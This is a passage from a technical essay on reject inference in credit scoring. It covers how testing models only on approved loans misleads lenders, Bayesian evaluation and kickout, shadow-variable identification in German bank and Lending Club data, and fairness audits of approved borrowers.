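Suppose applicants fall into three equally large bands, with default rates of 10%, 40% and 80%, and a model predicts these rates perfectly. The lender has approved everyone in the first two bands and no one in the third. The model's AUC is 0.82 on all applicants but only 0.70 on the approved borrowers, because the people who are easiest to identify as risky are missing. The approved borrowers therefore make the model's AUC look too low, but they also make the bad rate look better than it will be. If the lender accepts the safest two-thirds of new applicants, 25% of them will default. The safest two-thirds of its existing borrowers, made up of all of the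 first band and a third of the second, have a bad rate of only 17.5%.

Monedo's loans show both errors. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) tested an early version of the method on the same loans, when Monedo was still called Kreditech. A model trained only on approved loans had an AUC of 0.73 on approved loans and 0.80 on loans approved at random. Among the 30% of applicants it ranked safest, the bad rate was about 16% on approved loans and 21% on the random ones. In the Edinburgh data, testing on approved borrowers had made the AUC look too high rather than too low, so a lender cannot assume the error is always in the same direction.

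Worse, testing on approved loans can lead a lender to choose the wrong model. In the 2019 comparison of seven methods, labelling every rejected applicant as bad ranked second on approved loans, ahead of ignoring those applicants, but last on the random loans, with an AUC of 0.68. When Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues ranked 28 versions of self-learning by AUC, the ranking on approved loans had practically no correlation with the ranking on random loans.

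Comparing models on approved loans can also favour new models. In *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, Hand and Adams (2011) note that a lender usually compares a new scorecard with its old one on customers whom the old one approved. None of these customers has a low score on the old scorecard, but some do on the new one, so the old scorecard has a narrower range of scores with which to tell good borrowers from bad. When they simulated two equally good scorecards, the new one looked better, especially if the old one had been strict or the two scores were only weakly correlated. They then took loans from a major British bank and kept the 80% that an old model scored best. The new model had a higher AUC than the old one on these loans (0.661 against 0.633), but a slightly lower one on all the test loans (0.676 against 0.681). The effect is small here, but the bank would have paid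 to switch to a slightly worse scorecard if it had relied on the first comparison.

Testing only on approved loans can produce a far larger error. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that receives 100 applicants at a time, approves 15, observes their outcomes and retrains its model, for 500 rounds. When tested on its approved loans, the model appeared to have a bad rate of about 1.4% among the applicants it would accept. On a representative set of new applicants, the rate was about 21%. Much of this gap arises because the measure again covers the safest 20% to 40% of whichever group is tested, and that share of this lender's borrowers is roughly the safest 3% to 6% of its applicants. Only 30% of the simulated applicants would repay, so even a perfect model that accepted 40% would have a bad rate of 25%. Training only on approved borrowers had a much smaller effect. It raised the bad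 rate by six percentage points, and self-learning reversed about a quarter of that increase.

### Bayesian evaluation

Kozodoi and colleagues' remedy is to put the rejected applicants back into the test. The lender starts with a prior, which here means a probability of default for each rejected applicant. They suggest taking it from the scores that the lender used when it made its decisions, or from its current scorecard. The lender then:

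1. draws a random outcome for each rejected applicant, so that someone with a prior of 70% becomes a default in about seven draws out of ten;
2. combines these invented outcomes with the real outcomes of approved borrowers;
3. calculates the AUC, or any other measure, for the model it wants to test;
4. repeats the process at least 100 times and averages the results, stopping when the average settles.

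The test set should contain approved and rejected applicants in the same proportions as the applicant population. A lender in Monedo's position would therefore need to know its true approval rate, which it could not calculate from incomplete records of rejections.

The method resembles fuzzy augmentation, and for the Brier score, averaging over many draws gives the same result as using fractional outcomes. Fuzzy augmentation adds nothing to the training of a logistic regression, but rejected applicants' data are useful for testing a model because they restore the mix of applicants. Despite its name, the method does no Bayesian updating of the prior, because the lender has no repayment records for rejected applicants.

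Using Monedo's loans, the researchers estimated a model's performance with several methods and compared the estimates with its results on the loans approved at random. The table shows each method's typical error (root mean square), so lower is better.

| Method of testing | AUC | Brier score | Bad rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved loans only | 0.1234 | 0.0306 | 3.6 points |
| Reweighted approved loans | 0.1277 | 0.0348 | 3.2 points |
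| Doubly robust | not possible | 0.0506 | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.0111 | 0.0073 | 1.3 points |

The doubly robust method combines reweighting with a model that predicts how large the error would be for each rejected applicant. The method needs a separate error for each loan, so it can't produce an AUC, which compares pairs of loans.

Testing on approved loans gave an AUC estimate that was off by 0.1234, nearly seven times the 0.0182 by which self-learning raised the AUC. Bayesian evaluation cut this error by about 90%. It worked less well for the simulated lender, where it cut the typical error in the bad rate from 20 percentage points to nine, which would still be a serious mistake for a lender.

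Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated the monetary gain from each method, using an average loan of $375 and an average interest charge of 17.33%. On these terms, a lender that recovers half of what defaulters owe breaks even at a bad rate of about 30%, so a lender that underestimates its bad rate can easily accept too many people. The published abstract puts the gain at up to 2.07 cents per dollar lent for self-learning and up to 5.76 cents for Bayesian evaluation. The preprint's estimate of $29.27 per loan for Bayesian evaluation is harder to accept, because it amounts to 7.8 cents per dollar on a $375 loan, more than the abstract's maximum. It is plausible that Bayesian evaluation gains more than self-learning, but the size of both gains depends on the assumed loan terms.

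### The kickout measure

The 2019 paper offered a different way to judge reject inference without random loans. The lender trains one model on approved borrowers and another that also uses rejected applicants. It uses the first to choose a set of loans from approved borrowers whose outcomes it knows, then uses the second to choose from those same borrowers plus some rejected applicants, at the same acceptance rate. Some of the original borrowers lose their places, and the measure asks whether they were bad ones:

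kickout = (K_B / p − K_G / (1 − p)) / (S_B / p)

K_B and K_G are the numbers of bad and good borrowers the new model removes from the original set, S_B is the number of bad borrowers in that set, and p is the share of the set that is bad. The formula simplifies to the share of bad borrowers removed minus the share of good borrowers removed. If the original set has 20 bad and 80 good borrowers and the new model removes 10 of each, the kickout is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

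The measure doesn't use the outcomes of the rejected applicants who take the vacant places, because the lender doesn't know them. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues assume that all bad loans are equally costly, all good loans are equally valuable, and rejected applicants are worse on average than approved ones. Under these assumptions, replacing a bad borrower can only help and replacing a good one can only hurt, but the two effects need not balance. In the example, 20 rejected applicants replace 10 bad and 10 good borrowers, so the new set is better only if fewer than half of the newcomers are bad. Between 73% and 84% of all the applicants Monedo rejected would probably have been bad borrowers, so the new model would have to pick applicants who are much better than the average rejected one.

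Even so, kickout was a better guide than the AUC on approved loans. Across the 28 versions of self-learning, kickout's rank correlation with the AUC on loans approved at random was 0.41. This correlation is moderate and comes from one method at one lender.

*Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* found that kickout varies enormously with the acceptance rate, so it averages kickout over every rate from 1% to 100% and calls the result the "area under the kickout". The study also proposes a version of self-learning called confident inlier extrapolation, which labels a rejected applicant as good or bad only if the person resembles known borrowers with that label and a classifier is confident about it.

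On Lending Club loans from 2009 to 2012, the approved-only model had the highest AUC in most years. The new method had the highest area under the kickout in most years, with an AUC within about 1% of the approved-only model's in many of those years. A method that spreads labels between similar applicants had the lowest AUC in every year but the highest area under the kickout in the later years. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, a 2026 summary of the work, calls the trade-off between the two measures fundamental.

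The evidence for that is weak, because the study calculated the AUC on approved borrowers. At Monedo, this AUC was unrelated to the AUC on random loans, so a lower AUC on approved borrowers may not hurt a lender. The outcomes of Lending Club's rejected applicants are unknown. The study also simulated rejections among borrowers of another lender, Home Credit, whose outcomes it did have, but it didn't use those outcomes. In that experiment, it gave kickout ten times the weight of the AUC when choosing the final version of its own method, which partly explains why the method did well on kickout.

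### When staff override the score

Monedo automated its approvals, so its data cannot show how these methods would perform for lenders whose staff know things that are not in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues studied that case with a simulation. They gave each applicant three features, hid one from the scorecard, and used the hidden feature to override a growing share of the scorecard's approvals. Because the hidden feature also predicted default, the outcomes became missing not at random (MNAR).

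Self-learning beat the approved-only model at every level of overrides. The selection model did very badly when there were few overrides and improved as they increased. It overtook self-learning when staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions according to the paper's results section, or more than 25% according to its discussion. The selection model had also gained little or nothing in the Edinburgh studies when decisions were based on a score.

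Kozodoi and colleagues consider such frequent overrides implausible for lenders that rely on data, but realistic for some banks. They recommend self-learning for most lenders because it never did worse than ignoring rejected applicants. The 20% threshold is specific to this simulation, where the hidden feature was the weakest of the three at separating good payers from bad. If staff acted on stronger information, a selection model might perform best even with fewer overrides.

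Bayesian evaluation became less accurate as overrides increased, but it stayed much closer to the truth than testing on approved loans. The doubly robust method missed the true bad rate by more than ten percentage points on average.

### Where the prior can go wrong

The prior comes from a scorecard with the same blind spots as the lender's data. Kozodoi and colleagues checked how much this matters by adding random errors to the prior and shifting it up or down. Even with severe errors, their estimates of the bad rate were more accurate than those from approved loans alone.

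Bayesian evaluation does not necessarily improve every measure. In the example of three bands of applicants with default rates of 10%, 40% and 80%, if the old scorecard gives the rejected band a risk of 40% instead of 80%, Bayesian evaluation estimates the AUC at 0.66. The true AUC is 0.82, so this is a worse estimate than the 0.70 from approved borrowers alone. Bayesian evaluation worked so well at Monedo because the prior there was accurate, but a lender that has not approved any loans at random cannot check whether its own prior is accurate.

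If the outcomes of rejected applicants come from the old scorecard's predictions, a new model that ranks those applicants differently will look worse even when it is right. This method may therefore favour the old scorecard, whereas Hand and Adams found that testing on approved borrowers favours the new one.

*Hidden Tails* replaces the single prior with a range. It assumes that the odds of default for people without a known outcome are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for people with the same features whose outcomes are known. If half of the approved borrowers with certain features default and Γ is 2, then between a third and two-thirds of the others would default. The paper uses these limits to calculate the lowest and highest possible values of a model's average error on the cases it predicts worst. If one model's highest value is below another's lowest, the first model is better on this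 measure, provided that Γ is large enough to cover the true difference in odds.

An example in the same paper shows why this caution is necessary. A lender knows the outcomes of 25% of its applicants, who all have the same features, and half of these defaulted. One model predicts that everyone repays and another that everyone defaults, so each is wrong for half of the known outcomes. If all the hidden outcomes are repayments, the first model is wrong for 25% of the half of applicants it predicts worst, and the second is wrong for all of its worst-predicted half. If all the hidden outcomes are defaults, the results are reversed. The prior would determine which model Bayesian evaluation favored, and averaging over many draws would hide this dependence.

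A biased prior can also hide differences in a model's calibration between groups. In the invented example with two equally risky groups, Bayesian evaluation with the approved-only model's predictions as the prior would estimate about 31 defaults among group A's 280 rejected applicants, when 120 would have defaulted. The model would appear perfectly calibrated for both groups, although it understates group A's risk by almost half.

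Kozodoi and colleagues do not report results by group, so it is unknown whether their methods work equally well for different groups of Monedo's applicants. The random loans could have given a rough answer. About 670 of the people who received them repaid. If a fifth of those 670 belonged to one group, a lender could estimate, to within about eight percentage points, how often a model approves applicants from that group who would repay.

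## A German bank and Lending Club: estimating how far approval depended on repayment

Monedo could check its models because it had approved some applicants at random. Few lenders have such loans, so statisticians have looked for ways to estimate from ordinary records how strongly approval depended on repayment. In the logistic approval model introduced earlier, the coefficient γ_Y measures this dependence. It is easier to interpret as an odds ratio, e^(−γ_Y), which is the odds of approval for a future repayer divided by the odds for a future defaulter with the same recorded features. By Bayes' rule, this ratio also equals the odds of default among rejected applicants divided by the odds among approved applicants with the same features. In group A of the invented example, the ratio is six. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing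 Data* (2015) uses the logarithm of this ratio to measure how far outcomes depart from being missing at random (MAR).

### What a shadow variable adds

If an analyst knew every applicant's chance of approval, π, weighting each approved borrower by 1/π would correct for the missing outcomes. But π depends on γ_Y, which the analyst has to estimate.

The applicant population gives some help, because the lender knows how many people applied and what they wrote on their forms. With the right weights, the approved borrowers must add up to the whole population:

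Σ over approved 1/π = number of applicants

Σ over approved X/π = Σ over all applicants X

With k features in X, this gives k + 1 equations, one fewer than the approval model's k + 2 unknowns (a baseline γ₀, γ_Y and a weight for each feature).

A shadow variable, S, supplies the missing equation. It is a recorded feature that predicts default but, given default and the other features, had no influence on approval:

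P(R = 1 | X, S, Y) = P(R = 1 | X, Y)

The approval model therefore leaves S out, but the weighted total of S among borrowers must still match its total among all applicants. A selection model needs the opposite kind of feature, one that affects approval but not default, like the two branches. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) explains that the truth cannot be identified from data missing not at random (MNAR) without some extra restriction of this kind.

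Suppose that group A's application form had also asked whether the applicant rents, and that 25% of repayers and 60% of defaulters do. The staff ignore the answer, so they approve 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, whether or not they rent. The lender finds 320 renters among its 1,000 applicants. Its borrowers include 160 renters who repaid and 48 who defaulted. Let each repaying borrower stand for a applicants and each defaulting borrower for b. Then

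640a + 80b = 1,000

160a + 48b = 320

The solution is a = 1.25 and b = 2.5. The lender therefore approved 1/1.25, or 80%, of repayers and 1/2.5, or 40%, of defaulters. The 80 defaulters it approved represent 200 in the population, so it recovers the true default rate of 20% from its own files. If it had assumed MAR, it would have given every borrower the same weight of 1.39, which implies 289 renters instead of the 320 who applied.

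This method is much less reliable if renting barely predicts default. Suppose that 40% of repayers and 45% of defaulters rent. The second equation becomes 256a + 36b = 410, and the solution is the same. But if five more of the 280 rejected applicants rented, which could easily happen by chance, the estimated default rate would jump from 20% to 30%. With the stronger shadow variable, five more renters would have raised it only to 21.4%.

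### Months at the current address

Bücker and Krämer (2011), in *Reject inference in consumer credit scoring with nonignorable missing data*, applied this idea to 9,780 applications to a major German bank. The bank had approved 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. German data-protection law forbade banks to grant consumer loans based on a statistical model alone, so a person had to take part in each decision. Bücker and Krämer argued that this person's judgement makes the outcomes MNAR whenever it draws on predictive information that isn't in the files. Bücker's later paper gives the weaker reason that the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. If the bank based that judgement entirely on recorded features, the outcomes would be MAR.

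The files contained 13 features, and Bücker and Krämer had to leave one out of the approval model. They chose the number of months the applicant had lived at the current address because it seemed to have no bearing on approval. It was the least significant feature in the fitted approval model, with a p-value of 0.939.

The corrected default model differed substantially from the one fitted only to approved applicants, and a statistical test decisively rejected the hypothesis that outcomes were missing at random (MAR). Bücker, van Kampen and Krämer (2013), in the journal article of the same title, concluded that banks should not ignore refused customers when they build scorecards, and reported better forecasts of default. But the rejection of MAR depended on the assumption about months at the current address. By a result that Molenberghs and colleagues proved, some MAR model fits the lending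 records just as well.

Bücker and Krämer also tested their method on simulated applicants. With about three-quarters of outcomes missing, it cut the error in the model's intercept from 0.82 to 0.003. In those simulations, however, the single feature strongly predicted default and had no effect on approval, which made it an ideal shadow variable. There was no reason to expect one in the bank's data.

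In 2026, Bücker, an author of the original study, reproduced its published approval model, matching all 41 coefficients to three decimal places. He then tested how well months at the current address predicted default. Among approved borrowers, adding this feature to the default model gave a chi-squared statistic of 0.33. The usual standard for a feature in this role is at least 10, and a feature with no effect would typically give 0.45.

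Choosing a shadow variable because it is insignificant in the approval model makes such a result likely. A good shadow variable predicts default, so if default is related to approval, the shadow variable will be too. In the example with the stronger shadow variable, the lender approved 65% of renters and 75% of other applicants, although its staff never looked at whether applicants rented. Bücker saw the same pattern in simulations where the shadow variable was valid by design. If the bank's decisions were as closely related to repayment as the 2013 study estimated, a useful shadow variable should have been visibly related to approval. Formal selection procedures would also have ranked months at the current address highly, because they select features unrelated to approval and assume those features are relevant.

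The reproduction also revealed two coding errors in the original data. One recorded 402 rejected applicants as having been in their jobs for 558 months instead of about nine. Correcting it changes the published coefficient for time in the job from −0.002 to +0.0014. In 2011, Bücker and Krämer had cited this coefficient's change from 0.003 to −0.002 as evidence that correcting for missing outcomes mattered, but the coding error may have caused the change in sign. Bücker reports that neither error affects his conclusions about the shadow variable.

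### An odds ratio between 1.6 and 630,000

The 2013 study estimated γ_Y at −6.845 in the notation used here (Bücker codes a good loan as 1, which reverses the sign). At that value, a future repayer's odds of approval are 939 times those of a future defaulter with the same file. The standard error was 2.987, which gives a conventional 95% interval for γ_Y of −12.70 to −0.99.

Bücker recalculated the range by fixing the coefficient at a series of values, refitting the rest of the model each time, and recording how much worse it fitted. His 95% range for −γ_Y is 0.46 to 13.35, so the odds ratio is between about 1.6 and 630,000. For rejected applicants whose approved counterparts default at the bank's average rate of 4.2%, the bottom of the range implies that about 6.5% would have defaulted, the published estimate implies 98%, and the top implies practically all.

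Bücker warns that even this range is not reliable as a 95% interval. It rests on a chi-squared approximation that generally fails when the shadow variable is weak, and he has not established how often such ranges contain the true value. He relies instead on the shape of the fit. As −γ_Y falls below zero, which would mean that the bank favoured future defaulters, the fit worsens for a while and then levels off. It never worsens enough to rule these values out at the 99% level, so the 99% range has no lower end. Whether an analyst can conclude that the bank favoured repayers therefore depends on the confidence level.

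More data would help only slowly. Bücker simulated a continuous outcome instead of default, with a valid shadow variable whose correlation with the part of the outcome it tracked was only 0.05. Even with 8,000 applicants, a method designed for weak shadow variables gave a range with both an upper and a lower limit in only 7% of runs. In these runs, the typical error of a weighted estimate was 0.28, compared with 0.50 for an analysis that ignored the missing outcomes. When the correlation was 0.5, the weighted estimate's error fell to 0.03.

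### Two hundred and fifty borrowers for 3,900 applicants

The bank approved 63.4% of applicants who were already its customers but only 6.5% of new ones. It therefore has repayment outcomes for only about 250 new customers, who have to represent all 3,872 who applied. Even under MAR, the approved new customer with the lowest fitted approval probability, 0.33%, has to represent about 300 applicants.

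The effective sample size measures the damage. For borrowers with weights w,

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

which equals the number of borrowers if they all have the same weight and shrinks as a few of them dominate. The bank's 4,000 borrowers have an effective sample size of 342 with weights that assume MAR. With the weights implied by the published estimate of γ_Y, it is 154. A correction for all 9,780 applicants, with about 40 coefficients to estimate, thus rests on the equivalent of 154 equally weighted people.

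Keeping only existing customers brings the effective sample size to about 1,950 and the largest weight down to 50, but it drops the new customers, whose repayment the bank knows least about. The problem would remain even with a perfect shadow variable, because weighting cannot make up for the kinds of applicants the bank hardly ever accepted.

### Why a useful feature is rarely a shadow variable

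Bücker checked whether any of the other 12 features would have done better. Four of the 13 features showed no significant influence on approval, but the highest relevance among them was only 3.0 (chi-squared per degree of freedom). Only the credit bureau score exceeded 10, at 16.8, but it had the third-strongest influence on approval.

He then proved that one should expect this when a lender approves applicants with a good credit model. Suppose the lender's score is the best predictor of default it could build from its features within the class of models it uses, such as weighted sums. Suppose also that an applicant's chance of approval depends on the features only through the score, and rises and falls with it. Then a feature that improves the score cannot be a shadow variable.

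The proof compares two applicants who would both default and whose files are identical, except that one of them rents. If renting is a shadow variable, they have the same chance of approval. Different scores would give them different chances, so their scores must be equal. The same argument applies to every such pair, so the score ignores renting. The lender's score was the best available, so renting could not have improved it. Renting was a valid shadow variable for group A only because the staff ignored an answer that would have helped them.

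As Bücker states it, the proposition assumes that any other influence on approval is unrelated to repayment. The outcomes would then be MAR given all the lender's features, and an analyst who had those features would not need a shadow variable. The argument still works when staff have private knowledge, provided that it is related to the recorded features only through whether the applicant would repay, because the two people in each pair would have the same outcome.

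Looking for features that the lender "does not really use" is bad advice, because a feature it uses only a little is no better for this estimate than one it uses more. In a simulation, Bücker gradually changed a feature's effect on default from a form the scorecard could represent to one it could not. As long as the scorecard could use part of the effect, the feature's relevance to default stayed at about 1.3 times its influence on approval, even when its relevance had fallen by more than two-thirds. The feature became usable only when the scorecard could use none of the effect.

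The exceptions arise when the lender's aim differs from the analyst's. A scorecard that adds up weighted features would give age no weight if the youngest and oldest applicants were equally risky and the middle-aged were safe. Age would then be a shadow variable that strongly predicts default, although many scorecards sort ages into bands and would pick up the pattern. The analyst may also care about a different outcome, such as default within five years when the scorecard predicts default within one. Or the lender may have built its score on an earlier, selected set of borrowers among whom the feature did not seem to matter. Staff overrides do not create exceptions, because they add ways for features to influence approval.

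To use the first exception, the analyst has to know how a feature affects default in a way the lender missed, but that relationship is part of what the analyst is trying to estimate. Bücker does not know whether anyone can avoid this circularity, and wonders whether it is why reject inference "has resisted a shadow-variable solution for forty years". He considers a method by Maity more promising, which does not need a shadow variable but makes its own assumption about how approval depended on default.

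Two other candidates for a shadow variable have the same kind of weakness. The first is repayment on loans from other lenders, which Henley and the Experian analysts used in different ways. It predicts default, and the lender could not have seen it when it decided. But staff who recognised generally reliable people would have favoured applicants who also repay other lenders, so approval would be related to those records even among people with the same outcome on this loan. The second is demographic group, which can predict default among people with the same X and which American lenders are generally not allowed to use. But treating it as a shadow variable assumes that staff did not discriminate, and analysts often want to find out whether they did.

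Shadow variables are more plausible where the person whose outcome is missing decides whether to report it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) studies customer-service ratings, which many customers never give. A language model estimates each customer's satisfaction from the chat transcript. Whether customers leave a rating may depend on how satisfied they were, but once the actual rating was known, the model's estimate added little or nothing to predicting whether they left one. The method does not require the estimate to be accurate enough to give a single answer. It gives bounds, which were about 89% narrower than those without the estimate. A lender could extract similar estimates from its recorded phone calls, but the staff who decided on the loan may have heard the same calls.

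### Which features keep their sign

Without a shadow variable, an analyst can still assume a limit on how strongly approval depended on repayment and check which conclusions hold within it. Bücker did this for the bank's 5,908 existing customers. He took the nine coefficients that were statistically significant in the approved-only model and asked what they would be in a model trained on every existing customer who applied.

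The limit applies to applicants with the same recorded features. If it is 1.65, the highest that Bücker considered, a future repayer was at most 1.65 times as likely to be approved as a future defaulter. Each rejected applicant's risk then lies in an interval, which Bücker also keeps within the bounds that hold without any assumptions. The method moves the risks towards the ends of their intervals that make a given coefficient as large as possible, then towards those that make it as small as possible. In the table, positive coefficients mean a higher risk of default, the reverse of Bücker's coding. The middle columns give the coefficient under MAR and its range when the limit is 1.65. The last column gives the lowest limit at which the coefficient's 95% interval, which also allows for sampling error, includes zero.

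| Feature | Under MAR | Range at a limit of 1.65 | Limit at which the sign becomes uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau class P (the worst) | 4.05 | 2.78 to 5.31 | above 1.65 |
| Self-employed | 2.28 | 0.68 to 3.83 | 1.35 |
| Skilled worker | 1.67 | 0.47 to 2.83 | 1.22 |
| Credit bureau classes K–O | 1.33 | 0.07 to 2.43 | 1.22 |
| Credit bureau classes F–J | 0.83 | −0.12 to 1.75 | 1.16 |
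| Salaried employee | 1.21 | 0.19 to 2.18 | 1.08 |
| Time in the job | −0.004 | −0.009 to 0.002 | 1 |
| Number of loans: "other" | 0.85 | −0.32 to 2.06 | 1 |
| Age | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | 1 |

At the highest limit, five of the nine coefficients keep their sign if the analyst ignores sampling error, but only one does if the analyst accounts for it. That coefficient is for the worst credit bureau class, where the odds of default under MAR are about 57 times those in the best classes.

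The last three features lose their significance even under MAR, when the limit is 1. Their coefficients are the same as in the approved-only model, but their standard errors are larger. The approved-only model describes borrowers, while this one describes everyone who applied, including people about whom the bank has less information. Across the nine coefficients, the standard error grows by a factor of up to 1.87. A modeller who copies the significance tests from an approved-only model will therefore overstate what the bank knows about its applicants, even if MAR holds.

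A limit of 1.65 is also modest. In group A of the invented example, repayers were twice as likely as defaulters to be approved. The published odds ratio of 939 implies that, among typical existing customers, those who would repay are about 14 times as likely to be approved as those who would default. However, Bücker describes the intervals as conservative, and he has not checked all the conditions they depend on.

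### Lending Club's applications from 2014

The German bank's sample is small, so Bücker repeated his search for a shadow variable on Lending Club's public files for 2014. Lending Club funded 223,102 of the 1,839,397 applications in these files, and 41,161 of those loans defaulted. The files record six features for both accepted and rejected applications. With so many records, even tiny effects are statistically significant, so he compared how much of the variation in default and how much of the variation in approval each feature explains, using a measure that resembles R² in ordinary regression.

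None of the six features would work. The credit score was the most relevant, but it explained only 1.7% of the variation in default and about five times as much of the variation in approval. Two features predicted default better than approval, but all six clearly influenced approval. The 1.7% figure may understate how well the score predicts default, because Bücker could measure this only among funded borrowers, and Lending Club had already rejected everyone with a low score.

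The result depends on how the analyst codes the score. Lending Club had a minimum score, and 66% of the declined applications fell below the lowest funded score. A model that gives the score a straight-line effect cannot represent this cut-off, so it understates the score's influence on approval. In such a model, the score seemed to predict default almost as well as approval, with a ratio of 0.95. When Bücker sorted scores into bands, the ratio fell to 0.19. For any lender with a strict cut-off, straight-line coding makes the score look like a better shadow variable than it is.

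### Rejected and accepted files that measure different things

*Hidden Tails* assumes a limit, Γ, on the same odds ratio that the approval model measures, so it doesn't need a shadow variable. Bücker similarly assumed a limit for the bank's coefficients. Γ would have to be 6 for Group A, and the German bank's published estimate corresponds to a Γ of 939.

The study compares three credit models using Lending Club's 390,644 applications from 2012. The measure is each model's Brier score (lower is better) on the 5% of people it predicts worst.

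| Model | Approved borrowers | All applicants, Γ = 1 | All applicants, Γ = 2 | All applicants, Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703 to 0.759 | 0.682 to 0.773 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770 to 0.831 | 0.745 to 0.843 |
| Logistic regression, defaults counted twice | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782 to 0.833 | 0.757 to 0.841 |

The model that counts defaults twice is clearly the best on approved borrowers, but the worst on all applicants if we assume MAR (Γ = 1). The boosted trees are still better than both of the other models at Γ = 2. Their lead over ordinary logistic regression disappears at a Γ of about 2.2, and at Γ = 3 their range overlaps with the others', so the order is unknown. These ranges do not allow for sampling error, so they are narrower than they should be. A lender would not want to choose a model on this measure alone, because giving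 everyone a 50% risk scores 0.25, far better than any of the three models, simply by never being badly wrong about anyone.

The estimates for all applicants depend on guesses about people unlike any borrower, because 204,000 of the applications had no usable credit score or one below Lending Club's minimum of 660. *Hidden Tails* makes these guesses by training boosted trees on the issued loans and applying them to everyone. The trees give much the same prediction for an applicant with a score of 550 as for a borrower just above 660 with the same other features. So the study probably understates the risk of the weakest applicants even at Γ = 1, and a Γ of 2 or 3 may not cover the error.

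The study also documents that Lending Club's two files record the same features in different ways:

- For a rejected application, the file gives the applicant's credit score. For an issued loan, it gives a narrow range of scores, and the study uses the midpoint.
- For a rejected application, the amount is what the applicant asked for. For an issued loan, the credit department may already have reduced it.
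- Borrowers' reasons for the loan come from a fixed list of categories, while rejected applicants' reasons are free text that the study had to sort into categories.
- The date of a rejected application is the day of the application, while an issued loan has the month of funding.

These differences can make approval look more predictable than it was. The study's model of who received a loan reached an AUC of 0.994. Much of that comes from the minimum score, but a flexible model could also identify issued loans from exact scores that appear almost only among them because they are midpoints. A reduced loan amount results from the lender's decision, so using it to explain that decision is circular. Bücker's lowest funded score in 2014 was 662, the midpoint of a range from 660 to 664, so his data probably have the same problem. Some of the influence on approval that he measured may therefore come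 from how Lending Club kept its records. Grouping the scores into bands would reduce the effect but not remove it.

*Hidden Tails* could test its method only on issued loans, whose outcomes were all known. It hid about 55% of the 53,367 outcomes, making defaults more likely to be hidden, with a true Γ of 3, and repeated this 20 times. When the analyst assumed a Γ of 3, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models correctly and left the other 23 undecided. When the analyst assumed MAR, it ranked all 120 pairs (the original 60, plus 60 using the worst-predicted 10%) and got 16 wrong. Before any allowance for sampling error, the estimated ranges never contained a model's true error when the assumed Γ was below 2. The method therefore depends on the analyst choosing a good value of Γ, which can't be determined from the loan records.

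The study also identified which hidden outcomes would be most useful to recover. Revealing about 16% of them, chosen by how much each would narrow the range, removed 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. Learning the outcome of someone with a predicted risk of 5% and a real chance of defaulting changes the estimate much more than learning the outcome of someone at 50%, where the model is least sure. The person at 50% adds the same error to the total whether they default or repay. Outcomes can be recovered only if they already exist somewhere, such as in another department's records, and Lending Club's rejected applicants never had a Lending Club loan to repay.

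## Fairness checks made only on approved borrowers

Equal opportunity requires a model to approve, in each group, the same share of the applicants who would repay. A lender can see who repays only among people it has financed, so it will usually check a new model on past borrowers. A model can pass this check perfectly and still treat two groups very differently.

Suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 applicants who would repay a loan, and the lender's old policy approved 900 of them in group C and 500 in group D. In group C, a new model would approve 810 of the 900 and 30 of the 100 whom the old policy rejected. In group D, it would approve 450 of the 500 and 150 of the 500 whom the old policy rejected. If the lender checks the model only on past borrowers, it will find that the model approves 90% of repayers in both groups, but the rates among all applicants who would repay are 84% in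 group C and 60% in group D.

The true rate for a group has two parts:

P(A = 1 | Y = 0, G) = P(A = 1 | Y = 0, G, R = 1) × P(R = 1 | Y = 0, G) + P(A = 1 | Y = 0, G, R = 0) × P(R = 0 | Y = 0, G)

where A = 1 means that the new model approves the applicant. The audit measures only the first probability on the right. The new model approves 90% of the repayers whom the old policy approved and 30% of those it rejected, and these figures are the same for C and D. The whole 24-point gap arises because the old policy rejected half of D's repayers and a tenth of C's.

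A lender learns even less by auditing the old policy only on the people it approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that the approval rate in such an audit is 100% for every group, so the gap between groups is always zero.

### Cut-offs set on past borrowers

The following scenario would produce these numbers. Applicants have either a strong credit file or a thin one. Whichever group they belong to, 75% of applicants with strong files would repay, as would 50% of those with thin files. The new model does not use group membership and approves everyone with a strong file and nobody with a thin one.

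| | C, strong file | C, thin file | D, strong file | D, thin file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,120 | 320 | 800 | 800 |
| Approved by the old policy | 1,080 | 180 | 600 | 100 |
| Approved and repaid | 810 | 90 | 450 | 50 |
| Would repay, approved or not | 840 | 160 | 600 | 400 |

The old policy was stricter with all applicants in D, especially those with thin files. People with thin files make up 40% of the people in D who would repay if given a loan, but only 10% of those who were approved and did repay, so the audit includes few of the people whom the new model rejects.

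Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, analyse a lender that tries to correct such differences. Its model scores each applicant's chance of repaying. The lender uses a method that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, giving each group its own cut-off so that the same share of repayers clears it in every group. Few American lenders could do this openly, because of the limits on asking applicants which group they belong to. The lender sets the cut-offs on past borrowers and applies them to all applicants. Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for the gap that remains among all applicants.

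To calculate it, take a group g and a cut-off θ, and let

u_g(θ) = share of all g's repayers who score at or below θ − share of g's approved repayers who score at or below θ

The audit understates the group's wrongful rejection rate by this amount, which is 6 points for C (16% − 10%) and 30 points for D (40% − 10%). If the cut-offs equalise the groups' rates among past borrowers, the gap among all applicants is u_D − u_C, here 24 points.

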